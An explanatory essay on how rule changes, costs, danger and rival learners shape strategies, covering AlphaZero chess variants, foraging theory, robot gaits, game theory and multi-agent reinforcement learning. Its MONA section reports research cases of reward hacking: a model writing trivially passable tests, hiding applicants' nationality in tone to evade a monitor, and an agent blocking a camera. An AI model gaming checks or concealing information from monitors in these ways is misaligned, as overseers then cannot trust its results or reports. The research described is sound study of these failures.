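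When castling was banned for only the first ten moves, AlphaZero chose slow, closed positions and castled later. White's score fell slightly below the classical level, whereas the permanent ban had raised it above that level. Making a rule milder can therefore change its effect, not just reduce it. The permanent ban forces players to find another way to protect the king, but the temporary one mostly rewards waiting until castling is allowed.

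Pawn-back, which lets pawns move backwards, is one of the variants with the most draws, but it also allows bolder pawn advances. In classical chess, a pawn that moves forward permanently gives up control of the squares it leaves behind. In Pawn-back it can return, so advancing is less risky. In one game, Black chased away a bishop by pushing the pawn in front of its king, a move that would normally weaken the king's shelter, and brought the pawn back three moves later.

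Despite his expertise, Kramnik expected many more decisive games once stalemate counted as a win, and was surprised to find roughly as many as in classical chess. The journal version of the study, *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* (2022), reports 2.4% fewer draws in the fast games and 0.8% fewer in the slower ones. Defenders had enough other ways to avoid the endings that the new rule turns into losses.

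Human players have tested the ban on castling, with mixed results. *First ever "no-castling" tournament results in 89% decisive games!* (Shah, 2020) covered an event for young Indian players in Chennai, where 24 of the 27 games had a winner, according to ChessBase India. But *Vishy Anand wins No-Castling World Masters against Kramnik* (Ahmed, 2021) reported that three of the four games in a 2021 match between Kramnik and Viswanathan Anand, another former champion, were draws. *Caruana Edges Out Kramnik In No Castling Masters Dortmund* (Rodgers, 2023) described a four-player tournament in which at least 8 of the 12 games were decisive. The samples are small, and the Chennai games were played at blitz speed. People new to a game also make more mistakes, and Kramnik expected the extra decisive games to last only until players had worked out new openings. A high share of wins soon after a rule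 change may therefore be weak evidence of the strategies that players will eventually settle on.

### How much of the difference comes from the rules

The ten versions of AlphaZero also differed in the random numbers used in training. A later study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), compares four versions trained on classical chess from different random seeds and shows that the seed can affect which opening moves they favor. In the position where Black can choose the Berlin Defence, their prior probabilities for this move were 5.5%, 92.8%, 88.9% and 7.7%. The two versions with low probabilities favored a6, an older move that chess theorists consider about equally good.

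AlphaZero's tendency to play the Berlin Defence is therefore partly an accident of the training run, although the defence's disappearance without castling is not. Small divergences are also uncertain, because in that one position two of the four classical versions diverge by about 3.2 nats, more than the total of 2.59 for Stalemate=win. The position counts towards the total only in proportion to how often openings reach it, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as that between 2.59 and 24.23. But it could change the order of variants with similar figures, such as Pawn-back at 11.70 and Torpedo at 11.89. The piece values are more convincing, because all four pieces lose value together in the variants where pawns gain the most mobility.

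Tomašev and colleagues had no outside measure of how well AlphaZero played each variant. They thought it was reasonable to assume similar strength because most of the rule changes are small, but acknowledged that some versions might benefit from further tuning. If AlphaZero learned Pawn-sideways less thoroughly than classical chess in the same number of steps, part of the difference between the two games would come from weaker play.

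Draws also became more common in every variant when AlphaZero had more time per move. This suggests that all ten games may end in a draw with perfect play, as most experts believe classical chess does. White's score would then be 50% under every set of rules, and the differences in the table would show how hard each game is for AlphaZero at one second per move. Consistent with this, White's score in Torpedo falls from 56.8% to 54.0% at one minute per move. All the versions of AlphaZero share one design, so different variants might be difficult for another kind of learner.

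Chess is also an unusually well-defined environment. Its rules are complete, software enforces them, and the reward is exactly the result of the game. But the reward did not distinguish between ways of winning. With no discounting and no penalty per move, a slow win earned the same reward as a quick one. In one Stalemate=win game, White had a clearly winning position by move 55 but did not give checkmate until move 112. AlphaZero also occasionally captured its own queen when it was already winning, since this did not lower its reward.

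### Later work on changed rules

AlphaZero learned each variant from scratch, so the study doesn't show how a learner trained under one set of rules would cope with another. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the same learning method works for chess and Go, but a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. *CATArena* (2025) tested smaller changes by having AI agents write programs to play chess variants with shuffled starting positions and altered piece movements. Less capable agents often failed to produce a valid or robust strategy, and the gap between weaker and stronger agents widened.

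Researchers now also use controlled rule changes when training language models. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes sets of nine variants for simple games such as Connect Four. Each variant changes one local rule, such as which directions count for a winning line, but keeps the same board and number of possible actions. If practice on one variant helps with another, the researchers can trace the benefit to a particular rule.

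*RuleSmith* (2026) reverses the problem and searches for rules that produce a desired outcome. Two language-model agents play an asymmetric strategy game, one as an empire and the other as nomads, and a search program adjusts the game's numerical rules to reduce

imbalance = |empire's win rate − 0.5| + |nomads' win rate − 0.5| + 0.5 × draw rate

If the empire wins 70% of games, the nomads win 20% and the rest are draws, the imbalance is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.55. The agents are given the rules but have no training on the game, so testing each set of rules takes much less computation than it did with AlphaZero. Because the agents are untrained, the search balances the game for beginners, and long practice could reveal a strategy that gives one side an advantage again.

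## Costs, danger and the length of the future

Most of the rule changes in the chess study made new moves legal or old ones illegal. Other rules keep the available actions the same but change what each action costs, how likely the learner is to survive, or how much later rewards count. Biologists have tested how such rules affect animals, and designers use similar ones to train robots and language models.

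### When to leave a food patch

A bird hunting for grubs in one patch finds them more slowly as it uses up the easy ones. At some point it would do better in a fresh patch, but it finds no food on the way there. The *marginal value theorem*, which the ecologist Eric Charnov published in 1976, gives the best time to leave.

Let g(t) be the food a bird gains in t minutes in a patch, and T the travel time between patches. If all patches are alike, its average rate of gain is

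R = g(t) / (T + t)

The rate is highest where its derivative with respect to t is zero, which happens when g′(t) × (T + t) = g(t). Dividing both sides by T + t gives

g′(t) = g(t) / (T + t) = R

The bird should leave a patch when its current rate of gain there has fallen to its average rate over the whole habitat, including time spent travelling.

Suppose that g(t) = t/(t + h), the share of a patch's food that the bird has found after t minutes. It finds half the food in h minutes. The current rate is then h/(t + h)², and the condition simplifies to t² = hT, so the best stay is √(hT). With h at 4 minutes, this gives:

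| Travel time | Best stay | Share of the patch eaten | Average gain per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2 minutes | 33% | 11.1% of a patch |
| 9 minutes | 6 minutes | 60% | 4.0% of a patch |
| 16 minutes | 8 minutes | 67% | 2.8% of a patch |

The bird should stay longer in each patch when the journeys between patches are longer, although a journey 16 times as long makes the best stay only four times as long. Doubling the food in every patch would not change the best stay, because it multiplies every reward by the same number. If some patches are richer than others, the bird should stay longer in the richer ones and leave every patch when its rate of gain falls to the same level.

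Alejandro Kacelnik tested the theorem in 1984 on wild starlings that were feeding their chicks. *Starlings exploiting patches* (Cuthill, Kacelnik and colleagues, 1990) describes how he trained the parents to collect mealworms from a dispenser that made them wait longer for each successive worm, and how he varied the dispenser's distance from the nest. The birds took more worms per visit when the dispenser was further away, and the theorem accurately predicted the average number.

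Other tests fit the theorem less closely. In 1977, Cowie let great tits forage in an aviary with several equally good patches and varied how hard it was to travel between them. Some stays were shorter than the theorem predicts, but more were longer. Nonacs (2001), in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, surveyed 26 studies and found that the animals' stays differed from the prediction in 23 of them. In 19 studies, the animals usually stayed longer than predicted. Random mistakes would fall on both sides of the prediction, so the theorem probably leaves out something that matters to the animals.

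Some errors may come from rules of thumb that suit a different environment. Cuthill and colleagues made six captive starlings fly either 5 or 60 times between two perches before they could feed again, and chose the number at random each time. The last journey did not predict the next one, so the best strategy depended only on the average journey. The birds nevertheless took more food after a long journey than after a short one. This habit would have been the best strategy in a place where long journeys tend to come in runs. Six other starlings had patches that gave food at a steady rate and then ran out. They took the same amount after either kind of journey, which was the best strategy there.

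### Energy costs and gaits

Energy is another cost that shapes behaviour. Horses walk, trot and gallop at different speeds, and Hoyt and Taylor argued in 1981 that they change gait because each one uses the least energy only over a certain range. In 2021, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, tested whether a reinforcement learner would find such gaits by itself if it had to pay for energy. They trained a simulated four-legged robot without programming any leg movements, and gave it this reward at each step:

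reward = survival bonus − 20 × (error in forward speed) − 0.04 × (power used by the motors) − (penalties for drifting sideways and turning)

The survival bonus is 20 times the target speed. With a target of 0.9 metres per second, a robot that stands still gets a bonus of 18 and loses 18 for its speed error, so it gains nothing. A robot that moves at the target speed keeps the 18, minus a penalty for the energy it uses.

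Fu and colleagues trained a separate strategy for each of three speeds and found a different gait at each. They compared the strategies' energy use with that of a conventional controller, which follows a fixed sequence of footfalls and doesn't directly minimise energy.

| Target speed | Gait that emerged | Energy per metre, learned gait | Energy per metre, conventional controller |
|---|---|---|---|
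| 0.375 m/s | walk | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| 0.9 m/s | trot | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| 1.5 m/s | bounce, similar to a gallop | 90.7 | 93.9 |

If these figures are in joules, the trotting robot loses only about 1.6 points per step to the energy penalty, against a bonus of 18. But every way of moving at 0.9 metres per second earns the same reward for speed, so even this small penalty determines which one scores highest. When Fu and colleagues removed the penalty, the robot tapped its feet rapidly at all three speeds, which could burn out a real machine's motors. With the penalty, the learned gaits also worked on a real robot, with the feet landing in the same order.

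The comparison with animals is less conclusive. Fu and colleagues used the *Froude number*, v²/(g × h), where v is speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and h the height of the hip. Animals of similar build but different size tend to use the same gait at the same Froude number. The robot's three values were 0.059, 0.316 and 1.110, close to the 0.05, 0.30 and 1.10 at which sheep change gait. However, the researchers chose the three target speeds, so the learner determined only the gaits. Three speeds are also too few to show where the robot would switch from one gait to another.

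A cost can also make doing nothing attractive. Early in training, the robot learned to stand still, which used very little energy, and only later began to move forward.

### Paying for length

The same problem can arise for a *reasoning model*, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Longer reasoning takes more computation, so a designer may reduce the model's reward slightly for every *token* (a short piece of text) it writes.

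Suppose that a model has a probability of n/(n + h) of being right after n tokens of reasoning, where h is 100 for easy questions and 1,000 for hard ones. This is the forager's curve again, with tokens in place of minutes. If a right answer pays 1 and each token costs c, the model's expected reward is

n/(n + h) − c × n

The model should stop when the next token adds exactly c to its chance of being right. The best length is √(h/c) − h tokens, or zero if c is at least 1/h.

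| Price per token | Easy question: tokens | Easy question: chance of a right answer | Hard question: tokens | Hard question: chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 900 | 90% | 2,162 | 68% |
| 0.0004 | 400 | 80% | 581 | 37% |
| 0.001 | 216 | 68% | 0 | 0% |

When the penalty on tokens is low, the model uses more than twice as many tokens on hard questions as on easy ones. As the penalty rises, the model cuts its reasoning more sharply on hard questions than on easy ones, and at 0.001 its best strategy is to give up on the hard ones. A designer who looked only at the average length would see it fall steadily and might miss the worse results on hard questions.

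The best length also depends on when the penalty applies. Suppose the designer penalizes length only when the answer is right. The expected reward becomes n/(n + h) × (1 − c × n), and the best length is √(h² + h/c) − h. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, the model now uses about 414 tokens on a hard question and is right 29% of the time. It no longer gains anything by giving up, because wrong answers carry no length penalty. These numbers depend on the assumed curve, and a real model may gain less from extra reasoning or do worse with it.

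### Danger

Nonacs suspected that foraging animals overstay partly because the theorem counts only energy. An animal also has to avoid predators, and leaving a patch can be dangerous. He simulated a forager with predators that lie in wait in some of its patches. If it survives for a while in a patch, a predator is less likely to be hiding there, so its risk of death in its t-th period in the patch is

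0.1 × e^(−0.2(t − 1))

The risk is 10% in the first period and 3.7% in the sixth. Moving to another patch carries a 5% risk and then exposes the forager to the first-period risk again, for a combined risk of 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%. By the sixth period, leaving is therefore about four times as risky as staying, even if little food is left. The forager in the simulation also had to avoid starving, and in some versions to feed its young or find a mate. Its best strategy was consistently to stay longer than the marginal value theorem predicts.

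A simpler rule applies to a young animal that has to grow before it can breed. It should feed where μ/g is lowest. Here μ is the daily death rate from predators and g is the animal's daily growth. Growing by an amount G takes G/g days, and the animal survives them with probability e^(−μG/g). If it has to grow by 10 grams in a place that gives 2 grams a day at a daily death rate of 0.02, it would take 5 days and survive with probability 0.905. In a place that gives 0.8 grams a day at a death rate of 0.005, it would take 12.5 days but survive with probability 0.939, so the slower place is better. Nonacs reports that this rule has accurately predicted where the young of several fish species feed, but it can fail when seasons or deadlines matter.

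Danger also affects when an animal should start to breed. Suppose that a fish survives each month with probability s. It can mature at two months and produce 4 young a month, or grow for another month and then produce 5. Its expected lifetime number of young is

early: 4s² × (1 + s + s² + …) = 4s²/(1 − s)

late: 5s³/(1 − s)

Waiting is better if 5s is greater than 4, that is, if the monthly survival rate s is above 80%. At 90% survival, the fish can expect 32.4 young if it matures early and 36.5 if it waits. At 70%, it can expect 6.5 if it matures early and 5.7 if it waits, so maturing early is better.

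Guppies in the mountain streams of Trinidad fit this pattern. Waterfalls keep most predators out of the upper reaches, and guppies there mature later and at a larger size than those downstream. The biologist David Reznick and his colleagues moved guppies from dangerous places to safer ones and followed their descendants. The best-known of these experiments lasted 11 years (interview with Reznick in Sridhar, 2017, *Revisiting Reznick et al. 1990*). The later *Evaluation of the Rate of Evolution in Natural Populations of Guppies* (Reznick, Shaw and colleagues, 1997) measured how fast the fish had changed. After 4 to 11 years, or 7 to 18 generations, the transplanted guppies grew larger, lived longer, and had fewer but larger offspring, according to a press release from the US National Science Foundation (NSF, 1997).

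Fish in a safer stream might grow larger without evolving, perhaps because they can feed more freely. Researchers therefore checked the changes in the laboratory and found that the offspring inherited them, according to the California Academy of Sciences. In one stream, El Cedro, the males had changed within four years and the females a few years later. The estimated rates ranged from 3,700 to 45,000 *darwins*. One darwin is a change by a factor of e, about 2.72, in a million years. Over four years, the lowest rate would change a trait by about 1.5% and the highest by about 20%.

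*Predator-induced Contemporary Evolution, Phenotypic Plasticity, and the Evolution of Reaction Norms* (Gordon, 2017) reports comparable results from a similar transplant. After nine years, or 13 to 27 generations, the introduced guppies differed from their ancestors in litter size and offspring weight. They also differed in how strongly both traits responded to the food supply, so evolution had changed how the fish adjusted these traits to conditions as well as the traits' average values.

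These transplants changed more than the risk of being eaten, because guppies become more crowded when there are fewer predators, and crowding also affects how they evolve. A laboratory experiment by Alexander Kotrschal and his team isolated the direct effect of predation. Nature Today reports that they put 180 guppies in a tank with a predatory fish in each of three generations and bred only from the survivors, while 32 control fish lived behind a transparent barrier. According to *Artificial selection for adult predation survival*, the selected line had smaller females and larger early broods, as the theory would suggest. But its offspring were larger than those of the control fish, whereas in the wild, moving to safer water led to larger offspring. The interval between broods and the total number of offspring didn't change. Three generations is a short time, but the result suggests that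 predators' direct effect on survival can't explain all the differences between the streams.

In machine learning, designers can create danger by ending a trial early. Fu and colleagues stopped the simulated robot's run if its body dropped too low or tilted too far. The reward had no separate penalty for falling, but a robot that fell at step 200 of a possible 1,000 could earn no reward in the remaining 800.

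When Fu and colleagues trained the robot on perfectly flat ground, all ten runs produced unnatural, unstable gaits, even with a penalty for energy use. On uneven ground, the robot learned to lift its feet higher and move more steadily. So the regular gaits depended on both the energy penalty and ground that made careless movement risky.

### Survival as discounting

A fish that puts off breeding gives up something now for more later, at the risk of dying first. In reinforcement learning, the discount factor γ creates the same kind of choice. Suppose that a learner can take a reward of 1 now or wait ten steps for a reward of 10. Waiting is better if

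10 × γ¹⁰ > 1

which means that γ has to be above the tenth root of 0.1, about 0.794.

Now suppose the learner survives each step with probability s and gets nothing after death. The delay multiplies the later reward's value by γ¹⁰, and the learner is alive to collect it with probability s¹⁰. The reward's expected discounted value is therefore 10 × (γs)¹⁰, so survival and discounting combine into a single discount factor, γs.

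| γ | Survival per step | γs | Expected value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 9.04 | wait |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.891 | 3.15 | wait |
| 0.99 | 75% | 0.743 | 0.51 | take 1 now |
| 0.75 | 100% | 0.75 | 0.56 | take 1 now |

The learners in the last two rows make the same choice, one because it will probably die and the other because it gives later rewards little weight. As in the cliff example, we can't tell the reason from the choice alone, but in a safer environment only the first learner would start to wait.

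This equivalence depends on the danger staying constant. If the learner has a 75% chance of surviving the first step and is then safe, the expected value of waiting is 10 × 0.75 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 6.8, so it should wait. With a fixed deadline of eight steps, waiting for the larger reward is worth nothing, however close γ is to 1.

### Shortening the horizon in training

A designer can also shorten a learner's horizon to stop it from learning long plans that nobody wants. In *MONA* (January 2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proposed a way to do this that targets multi-step *reward hacking*. Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend, and the multi-step kind needs at least two steps that earn that reward only in combination. For example, an early step might weaken the test that a later step has to pass.

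MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval," takes the expected later rewards out of an action's value and puts an overseer's approval in their place. The learner then looks for the action with the highest

reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is a person's or another model's estimate of how useful the action will be later. MONA optimises each action as if γ were zero, so later rewards don't reinforce it. If the approval exactly matched the discounted value of the next state, the sum of reward and approval would be the action value from the Bellman equation, and MONA would find the optimal strategy. In practice the overseer's judgement is imperfect, and MONA uses the difference between the approval and that value to discourage plans that exploit the reward. A plan that works only by exploiting a flaw in later rewards gains nothing from them, and an overseer who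 sees no point in its first step won't approve that step.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. They gave both methods the same rewards.

In the first, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well, and then for the share of its own tests that the code passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate tests it never saw. Training with MONA led to lower measured reward but better code.

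Suppose, for example, that a thorough set of tests and a trivial one are both correct and each earn 1. The code then earns the share of tests it passes, which is 0.6 for the thorough set and 1 for the trivial one. Over both steps, the thorough set earns 1.6 and the trivial set 2, so ordinary training favours the trivial one. MONA compares only the rewards for the tests themselves, which are equal, so the model has no incentive to prefer either set and its existing habits can determine which it writes.

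The second setting involved loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. In the researchers' data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewrite, which the monitor rarely flagged. It described one applicant's finances favourably when she was Welsh, and more doubtfully when the researchers changed her nationality to English. Under MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference to its score.

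The monitor may not have caused the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid the information in its tone. They suggest that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training, and that this tendency shaped what it tried.

The third setting was a simple grid world in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the run when it detects the first box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in. Without discounting, the reward for the second box offsets the penalty for up to 100 extra steps. Agents with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera, but under MONA, with a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box as intended.

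In this setting, Farquhar and colleagues also varied the horizon and the quality of the approval separately. When they added random noise to the approval, an agent with a very short horizon often failed to complete the task. A somewhat longer horizon fixed this, but with a still longer one the agent blocked the camera again. Even with a lot of noise, an intermediate horizon gave good performance without the exploit, but a designer would have to find it.

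The approval also has to be based on a judgement made before the results are known. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues tested approval based on results by having a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision from each rewrite and using the score of that decision as the approval. Again, the model being trained learned to hide nationality in its tone, because the fixed copy responded to the tone.

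MONA also gives up some performance, because it almost by definition earns less reward than ordinary training and can't easily learn a good plan whose early steps look pointless to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. In the three settings, the extra reward from ordinary training came from the exploits, so the comparison doesn't measure how much MONA would lose where a surprising plan is better.

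MONA also does not prevent exploits that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, and a model could learn to win the overseer's approval with misleading explanations. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They intended it for later systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

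## Other learners as part of the environment

In most of the examples so far, one learner adapted to an environment that stayed the same. When several learners share an environment, which strategies work for each one depends on what the others do, so each learner's environment changes as the others learn.

### Where learning can settle

If a group of learners settles at all, it tends to settle at an equilibrium, where no learner can gain by changing only its own strategy. If a learner could still gain this way and keeps trying alternatives, it will probably change its strategy eventually, so the group has not yet settled. However, a learner that tries only small changes may miss a better strategy that is very different from its own.

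Some groups of learners never settle on a stable mix of strategies. Suppose that a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and that 50% of a population plays rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors. Against a random opponent, rock scores −0.1 on average, paper 0.3 and scissors −0.2. Paper therefore spreads until scissors wins more often than it loses, and the spread of scissors then favours rock. Under the replicator equation, the shares circle endlessly around the equilibrium of one third each.

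Biologists use a stricter idea than equilibrium, which they developed to explain why animals of the same species seldom fight to the death. Many had assumed that restraint evolved because it benefits the species. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, used game theory and computer simulations to show that limited fighting can also benefit the individual. An *evolutionarily stable strategy*, as Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) define it in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, is one that no mutant can beat once the whole population has adopted it. Write E(A, B) for the payoff of strategy A against strategy B. The usual formal test is that S is stable if, for every different strategy M, either

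E(S, S) > E(M, S)

or the two are equal and E(S, M) > E(M, M). The second condition covers a mutant that does just as well as S against S. It still fails to spread if S does better than the mutant does whenever they meet the mutant.

The textbook example is the hawk-dove game, in which two animals contest something worth 4. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and a dove gives way to a hawk. Two doves average 2 each. Two hawks each have an even chance of winning 4 or losing C from an injury, so they average (4 − C)/2. If C is below 4, always playing hawk is stable. If C is above 4, the stable strategy is to play hawk with probability 4/C.

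| Cost of an injury | Stable share of hawk play | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.2 |
| 20 | 20% | 1.6 |

The animals would get 2 each if they all played dove, so all of these outcomes are worse for everyone. But a population of doves is not stable, because a single hawk in it would get 4. The table also shows that raising the cost of an injury from 5 to 20 quadruples the average payoff, because it makes rivals less likely to fight. This can't happen to a lone learner, since a higher cost can never raise the best return it can achieve.

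Chess avoids this problem because one side's gain is the other's loss. AlphaZero's self-play could therefore tend towards an equilibrium without leaving both sides worse off.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The *prisoner's dilemma* is the best-known game in which the equilibrium is bad for both players. Each player either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so in a single round both defect and get 1 each.

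Repetition can change this. Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ (delta) of another one, and that both players use a strategy called *grim trigger*: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect in every later round. A player who keeps cooperating can expect

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

and one who defects at once can expect

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Defecting gains 2 now and loses 2 in each later round. The threat therefore works if players can expect at least one more round on average, which requires

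δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2

If the players also discount later rewards by γ, the product γδ must be at least one half, just as survival and discounting combined into a single factor for a lone learner.

Uncertainty about when the game ends affects whether players cooperate. If both players know that the tenth round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, because no later round is left for punishing a defection. Since both will defect in round ten regardless, the threat of punishment can't deter defection in round nine either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so in equilibrium they defect from the first round on.

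Even when δ is high enough to sustain cooperation, constant defection is also an equilibrium, because a player gains nothing by cooperating first if everyone else always defects. Where a population ends up depends on where it starts. The last column of the table shows how common grim trigger has to be before it earns more than constant defection.

| δ | Return from cooperating with grim trigger | Return from defecting against it | Share of grim trigger needed |
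|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.67 | it never does better |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | above 50% |
| 0.8 | 15.0 | 9.0 | above 14% |

Grim trigger also fails the strict test of evolutionary stability. In a population that uses it, a mutant that always cooperates gets the same payoffs, because nobody defects. Such mutants can become common by chance, and defectors can then exploit them.

### Rival mothers

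In some species, the strategy that evolves depends almost entirely on the number of rivals. Fisher's explanation for equal numbers of males and females, described earlier, assumes that males compete for mates across the whole population. In 1967 the biologist W. D. Hamilton considered species in which males compete only where they were born. In some parasitic wasps, a few mothers lay their eggs on the same patch, the offspring mate there, and only the daughters fly away to lay their own eggs. If a mother has many sons, they compete with each other for the same females.

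Suppose that n mothers lay equal numbers of eggs on a patch. A mother's success is the number of her own daughters plus the number of females that her sons fertilise:

W = her daughters + (her sons / all sons) × all daughters

Setting the derivative of W to zero, with every mother using the same strategy, gives the stable share of sons, (n − 1)/2n. With two mothers it is 25%. If each lays 20 eggs, 5 of them sons, each has a W of 15 + 5/10 × 30 = 30. A mother who switches to either 4 or 6 sons gets 29.8, so both changes lower her W.

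This equilibrium is also worse for everyone than another outcome. If each mother laid 1 son and 19 daughters, and each son could fertilise half the females, W would be 19 + 1/2 × 38 = 38 for both mothers. But a mother who then laid 2 sons would raise her own W to 42.7 and lower her rival's. Competition between mothers therefore produces more sons than are needed to fertilise the females in the patch.

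Wasp genetics changes the numbers slightly. A fertilised egg becomes a daughter and an unfertilised egg becomes a son, so a mother can control the sex of each egg. When brothers and sisters mate, their daughters get some of their mother's genes from both parents, which makes them more closely related to her than daughters usually are. Sons have no father, so inbreeding doesn't make them more closely related to their mother. The difference favours daughters, and the stable share of sons becomes (n − 1)(2n − 1)/(n(4n − 1)).

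| Mothers on the patch | Hamilton's share of sons | Share corrected for wasp genetics |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 21.4% |
| 5 | 40% | 37.9% |
| 10 | 45% | 43.8% |

With a single mother, both formulas give zero, which in practice means she produces just enough sons to fertilise her daughters. As n grows, both approach Fisher's 50%.

In 1980 the biologist John Werren tested a less obvious prediction on *Nasonia vitripennis*, a small wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae. When a second wasp uses a pupa that already holds another's eggs, her best share of sons should depend on how many eggs she adds. If the first wasp has laid 2 sons and 18 daughters, then by the simple count above, a second wasp who lays 20 eggs does best with 4 sons, and one who lays 5 does best with 3. One who lays only 2 should make both sons, because they can mate with the first wasp's many daughters. Werren found that wasps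 that laid alone produced mostly daughters, and that second wasps produced a larger share of sons the smaller their brood was compared with the first wasp's, as predicted. Selection had produced a strategy that responds to rivals, so a wasp can adjust her ratio within her lifetime, without her descendants having to evolve a new one.

### Competing for fruit

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind ran an early test of whether reinforcement learners would also become more or less aggressive as conditions changed. They put two agents in a simple grid world, where each apple gave a reward of 1 when collected and grew back after a delay. The agents could also fire a beam. Two hits removed the other agent for a while but earned no direct reward, so the only reason to fire was to have the apples to oneself.

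Each agent used its own neural network to estimate the value of its actions, and treated the other agent as part of the environment. After 40 million steps of training, the researchers measured aggression by how often an agent fired while both were in the game. Agents fired more when apples grew back slowly and when a hit removed the rival for longer. They learned to coexist mostly peacefully when apples were plentiful or removal was brief.

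Leibo and colleagues compared this game with the prisoner's dilemma by pairing agents from peaceful settings with agents from aggressive ones and measuring how many apples each collected. In most of the settings that formed a social dilemma, the payoffs had the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent did better by being aggressive whatever the other did, but two aggressive agents did worse than two peaceful ones.

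However, agents that gave future rewards more weight (a higher discount factor) were more aggressive, the reverse of what the repeated prisoner's dilemma would suggest. Aiming at a rival takes time that an agent could spend collecting apples, and the benefit comes later, so an agent that gives the future little weight has little reason to attack. These agents also chose each action from what they could currently see, so they couldn't use a strategy such as grim trigger, which depends on what a rival did earlier. When apples were very abundant, even agents with a high discount factor stayed peaceful, because one agent couldn't have collected all the apples.

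The size of the neural network affected behaviour in ways that the payoffs alone would not have predicted. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in the apple game, probably because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, two wolves hunted prey and earned more if both were nearby when it was caught. Larger networks made these agents cooperate more, because coordination was the harder skill to learn.

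### An arms race in hide-and-seek

Two years later, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, showed how long a sequence of strategies and counter-strategies could become. They trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated physical world with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each step, the hiders earned 1 if they were all out of sight and lost 1 if the seekers could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. No reward depended on using the objects. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers couldn't move and neither team earned anything.

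At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. About 75 million games later, the seekers had learned to climb in using ramps. After only another 10 million games, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there. The researchers expected the sequence to end there. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let an agent push itself along while standing on a box it was holding. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building.

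Each new strategy changed which responses earned reward, although the rules and rewards stayed the same. A team's reward was a poor measure of its progress because it depended on how good the other team had become. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered how to stop seekers who rode boxes. Smaller teams often didn't have time to lock every box.

How far the sequence went depended on the world in which the agents trained:

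| Agents per team | Boxes | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, varied shapes | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | 6 |
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, varied shapes | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3 to 9, varied shapes | none | 2 |

Walls mattered more than the number of agents or the shapes of the boxes. A hider can close off part of a walled room with a box or two, but in an open arena it has to build every side of a shelter. In the environment described in the last row of the table, the hiders ran away and carried boxes as shields instead of building a shelter.

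In another variant, Baker and colleagues also rewarded the hiders for eating food while out of sight. The food appeared at changing places within a central square. When each side of this square was one sixth of the arena's width, the hiders learned to build a shelter around the whole square after about 15 billion steps of experience. At one fifth, they needed about 45 billion. At one quarter, they ignored the food and built a small shelter for themselves. A slightly larger square therefore led to a different strategy, though the large shelter may still have been better but too hard to find.

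The researchers also tried a game in which the seekers gained 3 points for each piece of food they collected and the hiders lost 3. They expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, while the seekers couldn't move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. This took much less building and protected all the food at once.

### Competing for an audience

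El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when language models compete for people's approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, they trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The title alludes to Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, about competition that leads everyone to sacrifice something they value.

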